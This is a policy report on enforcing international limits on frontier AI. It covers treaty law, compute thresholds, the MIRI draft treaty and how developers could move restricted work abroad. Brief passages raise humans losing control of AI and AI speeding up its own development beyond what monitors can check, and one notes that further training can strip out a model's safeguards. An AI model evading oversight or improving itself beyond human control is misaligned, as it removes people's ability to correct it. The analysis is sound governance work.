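# Enforcing international AI restrictions: China, the United States and development that moves across borders

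## Why limits on AI are hard to enforce across borders

An international limit on AI is an agreement between states to ban or cap some kinds of work on the most capable AI systems. Its supporters mainly fear catastrophes, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or humans losing control of the systems they build. One of the stricter proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops all progress toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, also considers milder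 rules, such as a requirement to test powerful new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely.

A state that accepts even a mild rule alone weakens its own industry and, as Baker and colleagues point out, may still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. The limit therefore has to hold abroad as well. But treaties apply only to states that accept them, and much AI work can move to a state that has not.

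### Whom a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general law on which states a treaty binds. The parties to a treaty are the states that have accepted it and for which it is in force, and they must carry it out in good faith. A treaty creates no obligations for any other state without that state's consent (Article 34), which must be express and in writing (Article 35). If every country but one accepted a limit on AI, the remaining country could carry on as before without breaking the treaty.

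Lawyers do not much dispute the principle. According to the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), which covers a nearly identical clause in a later convention, the drafters argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions. One exception matters here. A treaty rule can come to bind outsiders if it also becomes customary international law, meaning a rule that states generally follow because they regard it as law. Limits on AI have no such practice behind them yet. Nor can the parties simply threaten a reluctant state with war until it signs, because under Article 52 of the Convention a treaty is void if someone procured it through unlawful force or the threat of it. (The article is about force. It does not mention trade pressure.)

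A treaty binds the states that join it, but companies do most of the AI work. A government that accepts a limit therefore has to pass new laws or use existing ones to constrain the companies on its territory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has each party prohibit and prevent the forbidden work "within their borders and jurisdictions". If a parliament never passes the necessary statute, the state is in breach, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not let it use its own law as an excuse, but a company doing the forbidden work there may be breaking no law.

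This section concerns binding limits, meaning caps that a state has an obligation to other states to follow under international law. A joint statement of good intentions does not create that obligation.

### What can move and what stays put

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose AI model. They first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which is the stage that needs the most computing. They run the data through a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and software adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training,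 which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. When the report came out in February 2026, the computing for one training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, already cost about $500 million.

Some of the things needed to develop AI cross borders much more easily than others. A data centre can hardly be moved, because it is a building full of chips with heavy power and cooling equipment. A company that wants its data centre in another country has to build a new one there.

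AI chips are small and valuable, and smugglers move some of them across borders. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A developer can also leave the chips where they are and rent them over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. US export controls require a government licence to send many advanced chips to China. But as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI, they generally did not stop Chinese customers from renting chips in data centres elsewhere, provided the customers passed sanctions checks and respected restrictions on use.

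Skilled staff can move to another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Their small number makes them easier to track, but it also means that a small group could take much of the know-how to a new country. They can bring the algorithms too, either in their heads or as code that takes up almost no storage space.

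The finished model, a file of weights, is the easiest thing to move. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall the file once a developer publishes it for anyone to download (an open-weight release). Users can also strip out the model's built-in safeguards with further training.

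Developers can copy some of a model's abilities even without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not advance the frontier by itself, but it spreads existing abilities, including those of models whose weights remain secret.

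### Counting compute

Most proposals for a limit focus on compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run models. Baker and colleagues argue that electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for all of it, and that data and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up so little room. Large numbers of AI chips, they reason, are bulky by comparison and have fewer innocent uses.

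A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while FLOP per second measures computing speed. A treaty also has to define which operations count, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the raw total or its equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

Chips also differ in processing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which for the H100 is 989 multiplied by 16, or 15,824.

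To get from chips to total FLOP, take 50,000 H100-equivalents running for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve half their top speed, a utilisation of 50%, which is also what Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs. Then:

50,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.5 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is a frontier-sized run by recent standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP and that the compute used to train the biggest models was growing about fivefold a year. At 35% utilisation, the same chips over the same 60 days produce only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates still cannot be sure whether the run crossed a 10²⁶ threshold.

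Such a line is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule bans an activity, requires a licence for it or subjects it to monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a threshold can refer to total FLOP or to the speed of a group of chips. The European Union's AI Act already sets one. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the developer. The 50,000 chips above would pass that threshold in under five days.

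The 50,000 H100-equivalents in the example would be a very large purchase for almost anyone, but they are only about 0.3% of global capacity, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be enough for thirteen such clusters if someone gathered the chips in suitable data centres.

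A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3× a year, at which a model that takes 50,000 chips today would take fewer than 2,000 in three years. The rate is quite uncertain, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, so the number after three years could be anywhere from roughly 6,000 chips down to 230. As the number falls, more people can afford to violate the limit, and outsiders are less likely to notice when they do.

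Training thresholds also fail to cover inference, the computing that a model does when someone uses it. Developers can now gain extra ability at that stage by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing laws and finds that every threshold applies to training and none attaches a duty to inference. As an illustration, the paper describes an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that does more computing during use. If that is even roughly right, a developer could stay a hundred times below a training limit and still reach the ability the limit was meant to prevent.

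Researchers disagree about how long a limit on AI can last. Scher and colleagues think one could hold if states also restricted research on algorithms, which would slow the decline in the computing power needed to break the limit. Baker and colleagues doubt that any rule can hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see oversight of the largest projects mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences before the ability spreads. A rule with this more modest aim is easier to enforce, since enforcers only have to catch projects that need thousands of chips for months.

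### Three ways a limit can fail

A private company that dislikes its government's restriction can shift the work to a country where it does not apply, by moving its computing, its staff or just the model. This is jurisdiction-shifting development. It is awkward because perhaps no state has broken a promise. The home government enforced its law at home, and the host never accepted the limit.

*A party cheats in secret.* The treaty clearly applies, but the other parties do not know about the violation. Even if they discover it, they may not know whom to blame. If inspectors find a forbidden training run at a private company, the government may have ordered it, tolerated it or missed it.

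*A state stays outside.* A state that hasn't joined the treaty can openly train whatever it likes. This hardly matters for most countries, because they have neither the chips nor the researchers. The worry is a holdout, a state outside the treaty with enough capability or influence to weaken it.

These failures can make each other worse. A country that stays outside the agreement and has large data centres is a natural destination for companies that want to leave, and Baker and colleagues note that it could also rent computing power to a party that wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues list countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects inside it as two threats that could make their own plan fail. They roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without enforcement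 elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. Those numbers are guesses from late 2025, but it seems right that each important state that joins makes the limit last longer without making it permanent.

The United States and China matter most because they have most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Scher and colleagues also expect that the two countries together could bring in nearly all other states, which no other pair could plausibly do.

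Enforcing a limit against all three failures involves six tasks: setting a rule, controlling supply, detecting violations, punishing them, drawing in outsiders and preventing exit.

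## What draft AI agreements would forbid and who would run them

An agreement must define what it forbids before inspectors can enforce it. The most detailed attempt to do this is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and a list of precedents. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

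### Limits on training and chips

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must disclose its code, data and estimated total FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China, on site at the data centre, must approve the run in writing. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. A university in Ohio that wanted to train a model just above 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would therefore need a Chinese official to approve its code.

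Scher and colleagues propose a separate rule for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many of them. The proposal accepts that nobody can stop people from running the released models. It instead limits how much anyone can alter existing models, by banning further training above 10²³ FLOP.

Under Article V, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) has to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Owners keep their chips and large data centres can stay where they are, but someone with a small cluster may have to move it into a larger facility and use it over a network. The threshold of 16 comes from the training limits. At 50% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored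 owner could not easily break the ban. Governments get 120 days to register every covered cluster. An appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which seems more realistic, though even that assumes nobody is hiding them well.

Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the data centre. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The treaty's technical staff can exempt training for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

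### A council of two

Under the draft, an Executive Council sets policy, funds the budget and appoints the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the monitoring. The Council at first consists only of the United States and China. The director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

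Other parties have little say. They can recommend amendments, and the Council can invite some of them to its discussions, but an amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree. A country like India or France would therefore accept in advance any amendment Washington and Beijing later agreed on. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is faster and reflects where AI power lies, and they leave room for more states on the Council.

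The veto is a bigger problem, because the Council acts only by consensus and must approve any challenge inspection, in which a state has to open a suspected site within 24 hours. On a plain reading, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and giving them access to everything the Technical Body learns. But a party that finds something suspicious this way still needs the Council's approval to send inspectors.

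Other plans distribute authority differently. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one multinational institution alone develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan to hold off the risk of extinction for at least 20 years, would also route frontier development through a single international body. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would have national governments impose the caps and a handful of chip companies build controls into the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also favour hardware controls, such as chips that stop working after a set number of operations until an authority renews their licence. They think a software version could be ready within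 a year, though a well-resourced state might tamper with it.

### Outsiders, force and withdrawal

The MIRI draft would require parties to refuse, by default, to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties. Ordinary chips would also need authorisation if they are made with a 28-nanometre process or finer. Sales of AI chips between parties would be approved by default, so access to hardware is the main reward for joining. Non-parties could still rent chips in a party's monitored data centres, subject to the same training limits, although Scher and colleagues note that the parties could end this access too.

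Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing disputes its status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

If trade pressure fails, Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone, party or not, on credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort. The state that acts must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A clause in the definitions lowers the threshold for action by treating any unauthorised development over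 the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that never signed could therefore become a target for training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they stretch to cover pre-emption. It is uncertain whether the threat would deter anyone.

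The treaty has no end date. A party can leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard arms-control wording. Under less standard terms, the departing state must send its covered chips and chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them during those 12 months, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would set the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider suddenly got enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, parties bound for a full year could fall behind. This assumes that the parties cannot see or stop the build-up, but the MIRI draft is meant to let them do both.

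Neither proposal has a precise test for when the limit should end. Scher and colleagues mention a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and a consensus among experts that the methods work. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would define the conditions. The arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed offer little guidance, since none specifies when its purpose is complete.

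### Why the limits differ by a factor of a thousand

Four of the proposals name a number. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Permission, licence or report from | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) |
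| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | None given | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Report from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny, and they want an expert panel to keep revising it. Aguirre's 10²⁷ cap is somewhat stricter than it looks because, according to an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, it counts data preparation and the computing a model does while it answers, as well as training.

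Most of the gap comes from the bans' different purposes. Aguirre set his above every model that existed when he wrote, as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He says a compute cap probably won't prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is quite low, and he relies on licensing and strict legal liability for developers to do that. *A Narrow Path* would also let a company train at 10²⁶ FLOP if it had a licence. (Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, also asks individual governments to require a training licence from 10²⁵ FLOP.) The MIRI draft has no licensing above its ban, apart from the exemptions, so the ban itself has to keep the world safe.

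Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI's governance team argues that this is a reason to stop early, and compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. The team also left a margin for better algorithms because it imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years later. One commenter on the post thinks superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, no government could enforce any of these limits.

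A higher compute threshold would be easier to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that outsiders are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips doing a 10²⁶ FLOP run than 1,000 chips doing a 10²⁴ FLOP run, but gives this little weight.

If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the thousandfold gap equals a little over six years of progress. The four proposals disagree about how many years separate today's models from dangerous ones, and about how much of that time anyone should use before stopping.

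Several 2025 models already exceeded the lowest limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. None was the largest model of its time, and MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars. The other proposals would allow all three without a licence.

If training compute keeps growing at the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs would use roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, several hundred times the MIRI limit. A model of that size would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* and a report under Aguirre's plan, but neither would ban it. If the trend continues, the largest runs will cross 10²⁷ FLOP during 2027, and caps that seemed generous in 2025 will start to restrict what developers can train.

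### Why the draft also restricts research

A cap on compute slows AI development but doesn't stop it, because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Someone could then train it in about a week on 16 H100s, outside any monitored facility and without telling anyone, even if every party kept to the treaty.

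Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Officials have time to lower the thresholds when the decline is steady, but a jump may come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might also succeed with few chips, in which case the chip rules would hardly matter.

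Article VIII restricts research that would make training general-purpose AI much more effective or much cheaper. It also covers research on spreading training across scattered sites, on better AI chips and on ways to make them. Officials classify each topic as "controlled", which means researchers can continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". The ban on prohibited topics also covers funding, teaching and publishing. Each party sets up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The United States and China may also place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

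The small number of frontier researchers would make enforcement easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team working on an unusual idea might need only ordinary computers.

The precedents are weaker than the draft suggests. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print the principle of the hydrogen bomb. The draft also cites US controls on cryptography, which ended in 1996. The best precedent may be the 1975 Asilomar conference, but the biologists there agreed willingly, and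 they gave up only a few kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA.

Still, the argument for limiting research is hard to refute. Finke also assumes that AI will keep improving under a compute cap. Aguirre, whose main provisions include no comparable ban on research, concedes that his caps will become harder to maintain and may have to tighten. Without research limits, a compute cap will either become less effective over time or have to tighten until it covers consumer hardware.

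### Objections to the draft

A halt would forgo many benefits, as Scher and colleagues admit. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that narrow systems for medicine or industry could keep improving. Their reply works only if the useful abilities come from narrow systems. A general model that is good at chemistry because it reasons well would be forbidden.

They also argue that a 10% chance of extinction is far higher than governments accept from any other technology. That is true, but the 10% is disputed. In the 2023 survey they cite, a minority of respondents (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpasses humans. For someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, decades without better medicine could easily be worse than that risk.

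The treaty would also require a good deal of surveillance. Governments would register chips, read training code and follow researchers' careers. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse for freedom, because a successful superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They would limit abuse by keeping the surveillance powers narrow and putting several countries in charge of them. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. It is less reassuring for researchers in authoritarian states, because their governments may sit in on the interviews meant to detect government cheating.

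How intrusive the system becomes depends heavily on the reporting threshold. Aguirre claims that his plan needs no privacy-shattering surveillance, since it involves only a few large companies and leaves their data and models alone. He can say this because reporting under his plan starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s, compared with 16 H100s in the MIRI draft.

Scientists would object to the research ban in particular. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea and promise to keep this one narrow, but they admit that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A broad ban seems more likely, because much ordinary machine-learning research aims to make training cheaper, and most of the people doing it have no interest in superintelligence.

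American critics would add that the United States would be giving up its lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the risk that inspections leak secrets. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are only about seven months behind. The lead is valuable only if the country that wins the race can control the AI it builds, and Scher and colleagues believe it could not. Others expect early AI systems to help solve the alignment problem, in which case a seven-month lead might give the United States time to do that carefully. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. The disagreement about the US lead is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is, which remains unsettled.

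### What the models of 2026 have changed

The draft relies on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer, so its inspectors look for forbidden training and let people keep using old models. That judgement is out of date, because as of December 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a frontier developer proposed that a US government centre measure "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. People still direct the work, so the forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite for automating AI research, with medians from 2028 to 2033, may still turn out right, but the treaty has a problem well before full automation.

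The draft permits inference, so a data centre can run a 2026 model. But if the model is inventing better training methods, it is also doing research that the draft prohibits, and the two may look much the same from the outside. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI can speed up its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures, and that checking compliance might become impossible.

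The treaty's plan for policing research is also out of date. It relies largely on interviews, employment checks and whistleblowers, which are all methods designed for human researchers. And if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do useful AI research, the treaty cannot reverse the release.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit also allows more capable models than it used to. At the threefold rate, a training run of that size now achieves what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year ago, and MIRI says that newer data suggest a much faster trend. The rules on chips are less out of date, because frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. An updated draft would also need a rule on inference. Aguirre proposes limiting running models to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but that is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and a team of AI researchers could do a great deal with less.

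### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign all this at once, and they sketch what they call a hypothetical path of six stages. It begins with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The second stage adds secure lines of communication, confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the two countries negotiate the actual limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then, eventually, building superintelligence.

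The early steps are easy, and most of them would be useful even without a treaty. The third step is harder because it requires each side to give something up, not just share information. Miotti (2026) was still arguing for a ban in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, and it is far from clear that the United States or China would accept one.

The stages have no dates, which is a serious gap because the plan gets harder to enforce every year. START, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. Over nine years, threefold annual improvement would cut the computing needed for a given model by a factor of nearly 20,000. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 5 × 10²², well below the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

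## How restricted work moves abroad and how law follows it

The draft agreements all leave it to each government to restrain the companies on its own territory, and a company can respond by moving abroad. Whether it does depends on how much the rule would burden it at home and what it would lose by leaving.

### When leaving pays

A developer that moves abroad escapes the restriction, and the host country may also offer cheap power or subsidies. But the home country and its allies may close their markets to the developer's products or refuse to sell it chips, and some investors and staff won't follow.

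Suppose a limit stops a company from training a model that would have earned $4 billion a year in profit for three years. All the figures here are invented except the price of chips. To train the model abroad, the company builds a data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents. The chips cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, and the building and power equipment bring the total to $2.5 billion. Persuading 500 staff to move costs another $1 billion, at $2 million each. The move takes six months, which leaves two and a half years of profit.

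| Way of leaving | Profit earned abroad | Cost of moving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre, sell everywhere | $10 billion | $3.5 billion | +$6.5 billion |
| Build a data centre, lose 70% of the market | $3 billion | $3.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Rent chips, lose 70% of the market | $3 billion | $1.1 billion | +$1.9 billion |

In the second row, the home country and its allies ban sales of the model, and moving abroad is no longer profitable. In the third, the company rents its chips instead of buying them. At $2 per chip per hour, 50,000 chips for 60 days cost only $144 million, so moving is profitable again. The sales ban therefore keeps this company at home only if it also can't rent chips elsewhere.

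Avoiding a mild rule rarely justifies the cost of moving abroad. If safety tests cost the company $300 million a year, moving would save it $900 million over three years, which is less than even the cheapest move would cost. A strict limit with a low threshold is much easier to escape. A training run at the MIRI draft's limit costs only about a million dollars, so a dozen researchers could move abroad with little more than plane tickets and a cloud account.

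Profit may not be the only motive, either. A founder who thinks superintelligence will decide the century might accept a loss.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have chosen their regulators for about a century. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and on the high seas that country has almost exclusive jurisdiction over it. Some countries register ships for foreign owners who have no other connection to the country, an arrangement known as a flag of convenience. In the 1920s American owners moved ships to Panama's register, in a few cases so that they could serve alcohol to passengers during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register in 1948. Owners who use these registers pay less tax and can hire cheaper crews. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage.

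Direct attempts to stop ships from registering under flags of convenience failed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. A 1986 convention set conditions for registration, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held, in the case of the tanker *Saiga*, that other states cannot challenge a ship's registration on the ground that it lacks a genuine link.

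Controls at the ports worked better. After the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978, fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. The main conventions on safety and pollution require port states to treat ships registered in non-member countries no better than other ships, so an owner gains little by registering in one if the ship has to unload in Rotterdam. Inspectors visit ships from registers with poor records more often, which gives the registers a reason to improve, and several of the largest now have good records.

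Port inspections don't remove the tax advantage, and they don't reach ships that avoid ports with inspections. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil avoid such ports, and some of them sail under false flags.

For AI, the equivalent of the port is access to customers, chips and cloud services in the countries that keep the limit. Enforcement is harder than at a port because an inspector can examine a ship's hull but can learn little from a finished model about how much computing went into it or where that computing took place. A country that wanted to keep out models from illegal training runs would have to make developers prove how they trained their models.

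### The birth in Mexico

In April 2016 a Jordanian woman gave birth to a boy whose mitochondria came mostly from a donor. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and have their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. A fault in the woman's mitochondrial DNA had caused the deaths of two earlier children. A team led by John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, moved the chromosomes from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, fertilised it and transferred the embryo at the clinic's branch in Guadalajara.

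The team could not legally use the technique in the United States. The FDA (2017), the US drug regulator, told Zhang in a letter that since December 2015 Congress had barred the agency from using its funds to accept applications for trials that involve heritable changes to human embryos. Britain allowed the technique under licence. Zhang told a journalist that he had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

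He was probably wrong about that. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, cite a federal regulation that allows research on assisted fertilisation only for sterility that doctors cannot treat any other way, and the mother could become pregnant without help. The highest fine they found was about $62,000, which wouldn't deter a determined clinic.

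Much of the restricted work turned out to have been done in the United States. In a correction, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano report that the team handled the eggs in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara. This allowed the FDA to act. In a letter of August 2017, it objected to the making of the embryo, its export without a valid exemption and Zhang's continued marketing of the technique. The FDA asked what he would do to correct the violations but imposed no fine. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*, Zhang took down his company's website and said he would comply.

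The practice then moved again, this time to Kyiv, where Zhang's team joined a clinic to form Darwin Life-Nadiya. WLRN (2018) reported that by 2018 the company was marketing a related procedure to American women willing to travel. Foreigners paid about $15,000. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of national rules, counts at least nine births through the clinic and reports that the clinic's own early data showed no benefit for older women, a large part of the potential market.

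The FDA could discipline a doctor who kept a clinic in New York, but it couldn't stop him from finding partners elsewhere. The practice stayed small partly because patients had to travel and the treatment didn't work for many of them. An AI developer's customers don't have to travel, since they can use a model over a network. Mexico's loose rules may not have been permanent, since conservative politicians there used the case to argue for a restrictive law. A country that hosts an alarming AI project might react the same way.

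### Legal grounds for reaching abroad

Territory is the least controversial basis for a state's authority, and it can cover acts that happen only partly at home, as with the embryo made in New York. US law could reach an American company on the same basis if it wrote its training code in California and ran it on rented chips in Brazil.

A state can also regulate its nationals wherever they are. Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to pass criminal laws against the activities the convention forbids and to apply them to its nationals anywhere in the world. An American chemist who makes sarin in a country outside the convention still commits a crime under US law. The requirement to apply these laws abroad covers only individuals, which would be a serious gap in an AI treaty because companies do most of the training. Britain's 1996 statute goes further and also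 covers companies incorporated in the United Kingdom.

Some states claim authority over foreign conduct because of its effects at home. US courts have applied this idea, known as the effects doctrine, to foreign cartels since 1945. The EU's AI Act takes a related approach by covering foreign developers that put their models on the European market, but it largely doesn't cover a developer that sells nothing in Europe and uses its model only in its own research. The effects doctrine developed around measurable harm such as higher prices, so it is harder to apply to a training run that might end in disaster two years later, even though an out-of-control AI would obviously affect other countries.

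Governments also regulate companies abroad through their parent companies at home. The US embargo on Cuba, for example, covers foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other governments resent this. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies to honour their contracts, and the administration dropped the measure within five months. The approach also fails if founders start a new company abroad with no parent at home.

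Applying a law abroad is easier than enforcing it there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to acts elsewhere, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. A government whose AI restrictions are broken abroad therefore has to wait for the offender to return, seize assets within its reach or ask for extradition. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and a host country that never accepted the restriction will have no such crime.

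The UN Security Council could extend AI restrictions to states that would never sign a treaty, because its binding decisions apply to all UN members. In April 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, enforce that ban and maintain export controls. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to criminalize forbidden training, which would also help with extradition.

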